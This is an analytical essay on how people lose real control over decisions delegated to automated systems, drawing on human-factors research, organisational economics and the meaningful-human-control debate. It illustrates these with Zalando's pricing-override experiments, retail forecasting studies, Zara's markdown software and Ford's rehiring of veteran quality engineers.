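# Loss of human control when decisions are delegated to automated systems in production, customer service and journalism

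## What it means to hand over a decision and keep control

People lose control of an automated decision when they remain formally in charge of it but can no longer correct what the software decides. This can happen without any malfunction. A firm gives a decision to software because software is faster and cheaper, and the employees who used to make the decision now supervise it. After a while, they may lack the time, knowledge or permission to change the outcome. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about this problem for decades, mostly in relation to aircraft and industrial plants. Economists know a related problem inside firms, where managers depend on subordinates who know more than they do. Philosophers and lawyers took up the loss of human control in the 2010s, during the debate on autonomous weapons.

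A decision can be handed over to software to different degrees. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a pair of headphones stopped working after five weeks and asks for a refund. The shop can have a clerk read the message, look up the order and decide. It can have software read the message first and recommend a refund or a refusal. It can have the software prepare everything, including the payment and the reply, and act only when the clerk presses a button. This is approval before action, often called having a "human in the loop". Or it can let the software pay or refuse by itself while the clerk watches a list of its decisions and can stop or reverse any of them. This is supervision with a veto, or a "human on the loop".

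| Arrangement | What the software does | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides alone | Nothing | The request stays open |
| Software advises | Recommends a decision | The request stays open |
| Approval before action | Prepares the decision and carries it out once the clerk accepts | The request stays open |
| Supervision with a veto | Decides and carries out the decision | The decision stands |

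Delegation means letting a system's output take effect unless a person acts to change it, so on paper only supervision with a veto counts as delegation. In practice, a clerk who accepts every prepared decision without reading it has also delegated, even if the shop's process chart shows approval before action. An override occurs when the clerk replaces or cancels one of the software's decisions. Escalation occurs when a case passes from the software to the clerk because a rule requires it, the software sends it or the customer asks for a person.

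Engineers have a finer scale for these differences. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A shop could automate the gathering completely and leave the choice to the clerk. Choosing and acting are graded on a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it acts without regard to the person. At level 4 the system suggests one option, at level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward the computer acts first and the person learns of it afterwards, if at all. Parasuraman and colleagues start from the premise that automation changes people's work as well as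 replacing some of it. They want designers to judge each level first by its effects on workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

Some researchers hoped the middle levels of the scale would solve the problem, because a person who still does part of the job should also keep track of it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this idea in a dynamic control task. Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical of what such scales can predict. In a reply to Kaber, they agree with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level on the scale only describes whether the person or the system acts first, so it does not determine whether the clerk could correct a wrong refusal.

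### Four conditions of control

To correct a decision, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and have the authority and time to change it. Delegating the decision to an automated system can remove any of these conditions, even if the person keeps the same job.

When she read every message, she noticed mistakes without extra effort. When she only supervises the system and can veto its decisions, she sees several hundred rows marked "done". If a customer accepts a wrongful refusal and shops elsewhere, no row records this.

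People lose understanding in a similar way. A clerk who reads complaints all day learns that one batch of headphones has a faulty hinge, but wouldn't learn this from seeing only "refused, score 0.81". Understanding is even harder to keep with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a supervisor may have no practical way to find out why an agent changed its plan, because the relevant record is long, technical and scattered across components. Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone who understands nothing about the output can still satisfy a rule that only requires a person to approve or reject it.

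People can lose some of their authority over a decision even when they can still override the software, for instance if a shop counts each override against the clerk's performance. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes a similar case at borders, where software analyses passenger records and picks out travellers for police to search. Officers may in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner considers this very unlikely, partly because police forces use each search, successful or not, to calibrate the system. His evidence on this point is thin, since it comes from conversations with people who know the practice, but the mechanism is plausible because an officer who skips a search also spoils the data.

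The EU border agency Frontex estimated that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner doubts that they get much longer to assess a computer's output. He also cites accounts that workers reviewing flagged posts for Facebook had a few seconds for each.

All four conditions have to hold at the same time. If each held independently in nine cases out of ten, all four would hold in about 66 percent of cases. In practice they are hardly independent, because a hurried clerk also notices and understands less.

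### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how these conditions disappear comes from process control, the running of continuous industrial processes. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates everything he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators get an arbitrary collection of jobs with little support, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

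Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his shifts watching may perform like a beginner. He also usually has to take over when the process has already gone wrong and calls for unusual actions.

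Keeping control also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguishes the operator's general knowledge of the process from knowledge of its current state. People retrieve general knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They acquire it by acting on the process and seeing what follows, and they forget classroom teaching without practice. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. To learn the current state, manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over and get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once in an emergency has no time for this and decides on minimal information.

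Research on vigilance shows that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So a plant needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. The firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks him to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer takes more factors into account, and does so faster, he cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the firm automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, his sense of what looks acceptable is a weak standard.

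Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training people, because the better a system works, the less often anyone has to intervene. In the refund example, the clerk gets two escalated cases a week, both strange, and has no ordinary ones to practise on.

Most of the paper is reasoning, supported by scattered studies. In one of these, Ephrath (1980) found that performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload. Bainbridge also mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She suggests that operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because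 a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the trend until it is beyond control.

### Automation bias, the out-of-the-loop problem and skill loss

Later work uses separate terms for the problems that affect a person monitoring an automated system. These distinctions are worth keeping because the problems occur over different timescales.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of an alert, against other available evidence, and it operates within a single decision. A clerk may refuse a customer's claim because the software recommends refusal, even though the customer has attached a photograph of the broken hinge. She may also leave a case unchecked because the software raised no flag. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree more readily with a system when they see its answer before forming their own. They also note that users whom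 an agent repeatedly asks for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as "approval fatigue". Adding an explanation to the output does not reliably prevent automation bias. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later studies he cites had better results when people received something they could check, such as a source.

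The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a process instead of running it intervene more slowly and less well. It builds up over minutes or hours. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), summarised by Wagner, drivers who had to take back control from an automated car regained basic control after about 10 seconds but adequate control only after around 30 to 40. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers roughly 280 metres in the shorter time and between 830 and 1,100 metres in the longer one. A driver can therefore appear to be in charge for some 20 to 30 seconds before he drives adequately. These figures do not apply to refunds, where a clerk can usually let a case wait. The gap between having the controls and being able to use them well does carry over, and it was much longer for Bainbridge's operators, with their half-hour in the control room.

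Skill loss happens over months or years, as people lose, or never develop, the ability to do or judge a task that a system now performs. The failure to develop a skill tends to get less attention than its decline. When an experienced clerk stops handling refunds, she forgets some of what she knew, but her successor never learns it and so has no earlier skill to recover. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about people who learn a task with AI agents from the start. Their paper argues for a position, and some of the evidence it collects comes from users' own reports. Ford's return to experienced engineers for quality inspection is a concrete case that raises the separate question of how large the loss is in a working firm.

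What a firm should do depends on which of these problems it has. A longer handover helps a clerk who has lost track of a case, but not one who never learned to judge such cases.

### Why firms check less, and what managers lose

Suppose the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and a clerk needs five minutes for each, or about 33 hours in total. If software prepares the decisions and a clerk checks each one properly in four minutes, the shop still pays for nearly 27 hours. If she glances at each for 15 seconds, it pays for less than two. A manager who asked for careful review of every case would give up roughly four fifths of the saving that quick glances make possible. The saving that justified buying the software is therefore also a constant reason to hurry the person who approves its output.

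*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Real authority tends to lie with whoever has the information. The paper's examples involve people: shareholders have limited control over a board, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A manager who does not know the options well can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she approves it because she would otherwise risk picking something worse.

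The model behind this is short. Let B be the profit from the option that the manager would choose if she knew everything. She learns enough to choose it with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply. The subordinate knows the options with probability e, and his favourite option yields her on average a share α of B, so α measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff when she keeps the right to decide is

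EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers the cases in which she knows and chooses, the second those in which she does not know and approves his proposal. She does best by checking up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

g′(E) = (1 − αe)B.

The right-hand side is the value of extra checking. If α and e are both 0.5, it is 0.75B. If both are 0.9, it is 0.19B, about a quarter as much. As the subordinate becomes better informed and more trustworthy, a rational manager checks less and knows less, even without laziness or automation bias, and her real authority passes to him. Aghion and Tirole show that overload has a similar effect because it makes checking harder for her, as does urgency, which leaves her no time to investigate. They mention directors who get involved only once the annual report is finished and then have little choice but to accept it.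 A clerk who first sees a case when the decision has already been prepared is in much the same position.

They also analyse what they call contingent delegation, which is close to supervision with a veto. The subordinate acts without asking, and the manager can stop him or reverse his action afterwards at a cost c. She steps in only when she would gain more than c. In the shop, if recovering a mistaken payment costs 20 euros in staff time and annoyance, every mistake below 20 euros stands, even if somebody noticed it.

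The theory is about people and applies only partly to software. In the original model, a boss who seldom overrules subordinates loses some control, but the subordinates put more effort into finding good projects. This incentive has no effect on software, so a firm that delegates decisions to it gives up control without getting that benefit. The manager in the model also knows α and e, whereas a shop has to estimate how good its refund software is, largely by checking the software's decisions. If the shop checks less because the software did well last year, it will be slower to find out that this year's products, customers or frauds are different.

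### Meaningful human control and quasi-automation

If someone can hold the right to decide without any real influence over the outcome, a definition of control has to require more than that right. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to influence what matters. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an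 action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They then extend this idea to processes that run partly through machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have acted differently if they had been different. Good average results don't prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but someone found that it relied on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, refund software that refuses claims from districts with a history of fraud may be right most of the time, even though it ignores whether a customer's headphones broke under warranty.

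Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system, understands it and answers for it. Similarly, a drunk driver who could not control the car is still responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. If the pilot could have checked beforehand whether the system would let him do his duty, and failed to, he is responsible. If he had no way of finding out, the designers or inspectors may be responsible instead. The refund clerk who sees a score and a button does not meet the tracing requirement by herself, so the shop needs someone else who does.

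Wagner approaches the matter from the other end and describes what its absence looks like. Quasi-automation, in his term, is an otherwise fully automated process that includes a human as a rubber stamp. He gives seven signs to look at:

- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified the person is for it
- how much legal liability the person carries if something goes wrong
- how much support the person gets, including psychological support for disturbing work
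- how far the person has to adapt to the system instead of the other way round
- whether the person sees all the relevant information
- whether the person has the authority to change the decision and regularly does so

Liability differs from the other signs because bearing a heavy share of it is evidence that a person lacks real control. Wagner suspects that some firms keep a person in the process to reassure the public or to have someone to blame. Including a person may also exempt a decision from rules written for fully automated ones, a gap that legal tests of human involvement are meant to close.

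As his last sign, he argues that a person who almost never disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. But a person would also rarely disagree if the machine were almost always right. If software gets 10 of 1,000 refund decisions wrong, a clerk who overrides exactly those 10 and a clerk who overrides 10 at random both have an override rate of one percent. To tell them apart, the shop has to know which decisions were wrong, which requires a source of judgement besides the software and the clerk.

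### The case for intervening less

Losing a chance to intervene, which has so far looked like a drawback, need not be one. If a system decides better than the people it replaced, and somebody can still change what it aims at, fewer interventions may mean fewer human mistakes. Bainbridge grants that a computer can make a fully specified decision faster than an operator can, and weigh more factors. Aghion and Tirole's manager may even benefit from being too busy to interfere. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control when it follows the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. On this view, a manager who sets the rule "refund anything under 30 euros within two years" controls the refunds better than any number of clerks deciding case by case, because she settles thousands of cases at once and customers get the same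 treatment.

This is a good argument, and it is probably right for small, frequent, reversible decisions. But it rests on two factual claims, and delegation can make both harder to test. Testing whether the system decides better requires a measure that does not come from the system itself. A company can easily count refund costs and handling times, but not the customers who were wrongly refused and left without complaining. Whether people do better or worse when they step in can also be measured, for example at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where managers can override a pricing algorithm.

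The other claim is that someone can still change the goals. That person is more senior than the clerk but has to meet the same four conditions: she has to notice from summary figures that refusals have drifted, understand why, have the authority to change the software (which may belong to a supplier) and do it before much harm is done. Bainbridge made a similar point that a supervisor called in to help an operator cannot take over either without having kept up the knowledge and practice. Control also depends on whether the firm has a manual fallback, meaning that it can keep the whole operation going without the automated system. A shop that has let its clerks go can still set the software to be more generous, but it has nobody to answer the 400 requests a day while it finds out why the software was refusing them.

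## Zalando: managers who can override a pricing algorithm

Zalando is a European online fashion retailer that serves more than 50 million customers a year. Software sets its prices by default, under the supervision of employees who can override them. Zalando has tested how ignoring these overrides for randomly selected products affects profit. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the pricing process and reports two such experiments, which covered around 700,000 products.

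### How Zalando sets a discount

A product enters the shop at full price. At some point the software starts to review it every week and sets a discount of between 0 and 70 percent. It forecasts the product's weekly demand in each country at 15 possible discount levels. An optimisation program then chooses the level that should bring the most profit while still meeting Zalando's revenue target. Limits on the program, such as a maximum discount and a maximum weekly price change, guard against bad forecasts. These are a risk in fashion because most products sell little in any given week and seasons are too short to build up a long record.

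Category managers then look at the results. Each knows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and picks out products whose prices she thinks she can improve. She may spot a style going out of fashion before the software can, or notice that Zalando has too much of it in stock. Category managers also said in interviews that they distrust the software because they can't see how it arrives at a price.

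When she overrides the software, she can increase a discount but cannot raise a price. She also has to propose the same discount for every country, whereas the software sets a separate one for each.

The category manager's proposal then goes to the pricing managers, who approve or reject overrides for their country in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's business targets but don't look at individual prices. Even at ten seconds a price, checking each one in a batch of 5,000 products would take almost 14 hours. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the pricing managers have formal authority over each override and the category managers have real authority. The process is also stricter with people than with the software, since a category manager's correction needs approval and the software's original price did not.

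In the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices, 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profit. Each euro of revenue at an overridden price therefore brought in less than half as much profit as a euro at other prices. The overrides may not have reduced profit, because managers often step in when a product is already selling badly. To measure the effect of the overrides, Zalando had to compare similar products with and without them.

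### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

Zalando began with a pilot that would put little money at risk. For each override a manager proposed, the software predicted the difference in profit margin between its own price and the manager's. The company included only the half of the overrides with the worst predictions. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 product-country combinations.

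Zalando sorted these combinations into 5,593 clusters of products that customers were unlikely to swap for products in another cluster. Assigning the combinations to the treatment and control groups individually would have distorted the comparison, because a customer who finds one pair of boots more expensive may buy a similar pair from the other group. Zalando put clusters with similar revenue into sets of 32 and randomly drew 16 from each set for the treatment group. For 15 days, it blocked every override in the treatment group and applied overrides as usual in the control group. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change what they proposed.

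Blocking managers' overrides raised prices by about 30 percent. Sales fell by 65 percent and revenue by 60 percent, but profit rose by 237 percent. In the treatment group, prices also varied more from country to country, which supports the explanation that managers lose money by giving every country the same discount.

Because profit can be negative, Huelden and colleagues calculated the 237 percent rise by dividing the change in profit by the absolute size of the profit or loss they would have expected without blocking. The rise could mean that a profit of 100 euros became 337, or that a loss of 100 euros became a profit of 137. They do not publish the amounts in euros. The pilot stopped after 15 days, when the treatment group had sold far less of its stock than the control group. If Zalando later had to clear the unsold stock at a deep discount, it would have lost part of the gain.

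### Blocking all overrides

The pilot could not show whether overrides are harmful in general, because it left out the half that looked better. Zalando then ran a larger experiment on its whole assortment of 650,000 products in eight countries, or around five million product-country combinations. It again assigned clusters at random, this time separately within each country, and blocked all overrides in the treatment group for 13 days. Managers had proposed overrides and received approval for them on about 7 percent of the combinations.

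Across all products, blocking had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. The effects were much larger on the products with an approved override:

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: the half that looked worst | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Whole assortment: all overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Whole assortment: the half that looked worse | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
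| Whole assortment: the half that looked better | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The results of the two experiments are compatible because the experiments blocked different overrides. The pilot blocked only those that the software predicted would do badly, and profit rose. The larger experiment blocked good and bad overrides together, and the effects partly cancelled out. When Huelden and colleagues separated the two kinds, they found that blocking the better half reduced Zalando's profit on those products by about a third. Some of the category managers' overrides therefore added substantial profit, and the software could predict fairly well which ones.

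The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, on which the experiments differ widely. Blocking the worse half of overrides raised profit by 237 percent in the pilot and by an uncertain 11 percent in the larger experiment. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but this can't explain such a wide gap. The overrides in the pilot were much deeper discounts, and a small starting profit can inflate a percentage increase.

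The effect of blocking all overrides was not statistically significant, but blocking them could still have reduced profit. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall in profit of about 29 percent to a rise of about 4 percent. A simpler calculation in the appendix, which ignores the weeks before the experiment, estimates a fall of about 30 percent, which is borderline significant. The experiment doesn't support abolishing overrides, and it weakly suggests that doing so would reduce profit.

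Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and the study is a discussion paper, which its publisher describes as work in progress. Working there gave them access to the data and let them experiment on a running business, but outsiders cannot check the profits behind the percentages. Zalando might like to hear that its software can separate good overrides from bad ones. The finding that it earns less when the software runs without the better half of the overrides is less convenient for the company, and therefore a little more credible.

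### Car parts and clearance sales

Another retailer, which sells replacement car parts, had similarly mixed results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment in which the retailer's merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average, but the effect depended on the product's stage. Overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This makes sense if the tool has little history to learn from when a product is new, while a merchant may already know why customers want it.

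The same two researchers and a colleague later found the opposite average effect. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment at a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm calculated how much stock to hold. Profit was 4.92 percent higher with their changes than with automation alone. One possible reason is that the merchants contributed what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the algorithm. The studies differ in other ways, so they can't settle whether it is better to override a forecast or a final decision. Laboratory work also suggests that people's forecasts can improve an algorithm's decisions. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises eight experiments by Flicker (2025), in which estimates of demand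 made by correcting managers' forecasts led to better stock decisions than managers' own orders or an algorithm alone.

The gains at the spare-parts chain came mostly from a small share of the 17,476 items in the experiment, which involved 24 merchants. The study's web appendix ranks the items by their gross margin in the previous year. The top tenth produced about two thirds of the total benefit, and the top fifth produced 97 percent. In some low-margin groups, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for around 80 percent of established products, whether the margin was high or low. The chain could have spared them much of this work with almost no loss of profit.

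At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, software recommended markdowns for clearance sales and a manager for each country decided whether to follow them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied seven of these sales. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6 percent, but after Zara introduced the system in 2010, managers often ignored it. They were used to watching how quickly stock ran out, while the software was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale. According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, managers cut prices when the software advised keeping them unchanged, and those who deviated more often earned less revenue. This last finding is a correlation, and managers in difficult markets may have had more reason to deviate.

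Zara then made two changes to what managers saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the advice. Later it added a reference point so that they could tell whether a figure was good or bad. After both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from a base of 46.4 percent, though they still rejected more than four in ten. The changes improved managers' understanding, another of the four conditions of control, without reducing their authority.

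In countries where Zara runs its own stores, each additional price a manager had to set went with a 6.8 percent higher probability of deviating from the software and with larger deviations. This was unexpected, because if overload makes checking harder, as Aghion and Tirole assume, managers with more prices to set should follow the software more. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to do so. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca connect the deviations in Zara's own stores with an old rule of thumb, by which managers merged price categories to have fewer decisions to make. People in a hurry may therefore fall back on habit rather than follow the software.

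### When an override pays

Whether a firm gains from overrides depends on how often they are right and on how much is at stake each time. Suppose that 40 percent of a firm's proposed overrides gain 5 euros each and the other 60 percent lose 4 euros each. The average override is then worth

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4 euros.

The firm would do better to block all overrides than to allow them all. If a good override gains G and a bad one loses L, allowing them helps the firm only if managers are right in more than L/(G + L) of cases. Here the threshold is 4/9, or about 44 percent, so overrides can help even when managers are wrong more often than right.

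Now suppose the firm has a filter that stops three quarters of the bad overrides and a tenth of the good ones. Out of 100 proposed overrides, 36 good and 15 bad ones get through. The good ones gain 180 euros and the bad ones lose 60, for a net gain of 120 euros, or 1.2 euros per proposed override. Even an imperfect filter thus turns a loss into a gain without any improvement in the managers' judgment. Huelden and colleagues propose this kind of filter for Zalando, using the predicted difference in margin that they had already used to rank the overrides.

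A manager can also know something useful and still do harm by reacting too strongly. If a forecast is 10 units too low and she adds 8, she has improved it. If she adds 25, she was right about the direction, but the forecast is now 15 units too high. Kesavan and colleagues give a general version of this condition. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the manager's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

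var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The adjustment adds variance, var(η), and makes the forecast steadier only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). She has to offset the algorithm's errors by enough to outweigh the noise she adds. The merchants at the spare-parts chain met this condition. Their adjustments added a variance of 2,361, but the covariance term removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,768.

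Many people fail such a test because they don't vary their trust in the algorithm enough. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in constant proportions, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. As a result, they follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable private information and not closely enough when they have none. Telling them which inputs the algorithm uses reduced the problem. At Zalando, for instance, a manager who knew that the forecast already included last week's sales would have less reason to correct for them again.

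### An algorithm that judges its overseers

The filter would raise profit if it kept working as well as it did in the experiments, but it takes away category managers' authority to change a price alone and gives it to the people who build the filter and decide how strict it is. A manager may still notice a bad price and understand what is wrong with it, but she can now correct the pricing software only if the filter, which is also software, accepts her correction. The people in charge of the filter can use their authority well if they learn when the filter is wrong.

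The filter may cost the firm most when it most needs its managers, because the filter can be wrong for the same reason as the price. Zalando's ranking relies on algorithmic forecasts and uses the company's existing tools. If those forecasts miss a sudden change in fashion, the software will set a poor price, and the filter will probably reject a manager's correction. In the invented example, suppose that the forecasts are wrong for a season, so that 70 percent of the overrides are now good. Without a filter, the overrides would gain 2.3 euros on average. If the filter still stops three quarters of the bad ones but now also stops 60 percent of the good ones, the average gain falls to 1.1 euros.

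A person's judgement is most useful as a safeguard when it doesn't depend on the model she is checking. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) examines what an analyst can do if a pricing algorithm has the wrong model of demand and she can't tell. She can choose whichever of the firm's past prices earned the most on average. She can also match a competitor's price, which improves on the algorithm as long as the competitor hasn't priced far too low. Both methods are crude, but errors in the algorithm's model don't affect them. A filter based on that model could therefore block a valid correction.

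The software can predict that a manager's price will do well, yet not choose that price itself. Huelden and colleagues think this is because of limits on the optimiser, which prevent large changes when the forecast is uncertain. Managers may exceed those limits. When a manager proposes a deep discount and the software also predicts that it will do well, Zalando has two reasons to accept a price that it would not let the software set alone. If the researchers are right, part of the value of the better overrides comes from relaxing the limits, and a firm might get some of that value by setting them more cleverly. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

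Firms can also decide in advance which cases a person should handle. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer using that person's past prices. When salespeople saw their model's recommendation, profit on those quotes was 11 percent higher than in a control group. They calculated that the model would do better on most quotes but that people would do better on unusual or complex ones, and recommended combining the two. If a firm gave its salespeople the unusual quotes on this basis, they would have full authority over fewer prices. A category manager working under a filter can propose changes to any price, but can't be sure that they will take effect.

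A manager may also behave differently once she knows about the filter. Zalando's pilot can't show how, because its managers did not know that the company was ignoring some of their proposals. They might prepare their proposals more carefully, or they might learn to propose only what the filter accepts, in which case the firm would be paying them to imitate its software. The right to override also affects how willingly people delegate decisions. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants delegated more when they had that right.

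### What the algorithm learns from overrides

When a manager overrides a price, this may also affect the prices that the software sets later, because the software learns from sales. If the software chooses a 30 percent discount on boots and a manager changes it to 50, Zalando finds out how many boots it sells at half price, but not how many it would have sold at 30 percent off. The manager therefore can't tell whether the original price was a mistake, and the software has no data from which to learn this.

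*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) contains a simple model of this situation. The person in charge accepts the recommended price with a probability p, which depends on the circumstances, and otherwise sets her own. When p is between 0 and 1, the sales data come from a mixture of the algorithm's prices and hers, and her choice of which recommendations to accept affects what the algorithm can learn from the data.

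Suppose a popular boot would sell 100 pairs at 30 percent off and 140 at 50 percent off, while an unpopular one would sell 40 and 60. The manager discounts the popular boot by 30 percent and the unpopular one by 50 percent. The records then show 100 pairs sold at the smaller discount and 60 at the larger one. An algorithm that treated the two boots as equivalent would predict that deeper discounts reduce sales, even though they increase sales of both boots. This error is a practical concern at Zalando, where the main forecasting model treats pricing as a prediction problem. Zalando's researchers have recently started to build cause and effect into their forecasts.

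Overrides can also improve what an algorithm learns, by producing results for prices it would never have tried. Maxime Cohen and three co-authors study both effects in a theoretical paper. According to a summary by CRA, the consulting firm where Cohen works (*Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing*, 2026), a manager and an algorithm together can earn more than either alone. The manager's judgement must differ enough from the algorithm's for the algorithm to learn from it, but not be so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's advantage. The timing of overrides matters most, since early ones are useful mainly because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most useful when they correct its errors. A product's profit in the two weeks after an early override may therefore understate the override's value.

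Overrides also provide information. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* uses managers' reactions to recommended prices as data for estimating demand. A firm can do something similar if it records every proposed override, including those it rejects. If category managers in several parts of the range all start asking for deeper discounts on the same colour, their requests are evidence about demand for that colour, even if the firm rejects them all.

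A filter blocks the prices that the software expects to fail, so the firm never sees how they would have done and cannot correct predictions that were too pessimistic. Letting through a small random share of the rejected overrides would solve much of this problem. If Zalando let through one in twenty, it would lose a little money on the bad ones, but it would continuously test whether the filter still worked and give the people in charge the evidence they need to correct it.

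### What profit leaves out

Both experiments judged overrides by about two weeks of results, and some benefits of keeping people in charge rarely appear in so short a period. One is protection against rare but very large mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two cases in which software set prices automatically by following competitors. In one, a textbook was listed at 23 million dollars. In the other, thousands of products were listed at a penny, and small vendors lost up to 100,000 pounds.

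If human supervision costs a firm 20,000 euros a year in bad overrides but prevents a 500,000-euro failure once every 20 years, it saves an average of 25,000 euros a year, which is more than it costs. But the chance of such a failure occurring during a 13-day experiment is less than one in 500, so the results of almost every such experiment would favor stopping managers from overriding the algorithm.

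This argument applies only if the managers could prevent the failure. At Zalando they can lower a price but not raise it, so they couldn't correct boots on sale for a penny. The software's own limits, such as the maximum discount of 70 percent, protect well against absurd prices like that. They don't help when every price looks reasonable but the whole range is slightly too cheap. In that case, somebody has to be able to notice the pattern and change the software's settings.

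Category managers are also part of Zalando's manual fallback, which depends on their skill at pricing. Blocking their overrides for 13 days would hardly affect that skill, but a filter that rejected most of their proposals for several years might weaken it.

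## Ford: automated quality inspection and the return of experienced engineers

In June 2026 the American carmaker Ford told reporters that it had relied too much on automated quality systems and had added about 350 veteran engineers over three years to correct this. Unlike Zalando, where the managers who could correct a price were still at work, Ford had already lost some of the people who could have noticed what the automated tools missed. Their departure explains the loss of control fairly well, but it is harder to say how much the veterans have improved Ford's cars, because Ford changed many other things in the same years.

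### What Ford said in June 2026

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements" would be enough to produce a high-quality product. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* also quotes the chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra: "We had been relying more and more on automated quality systems". Neither man said in these remarks which systems he meant.

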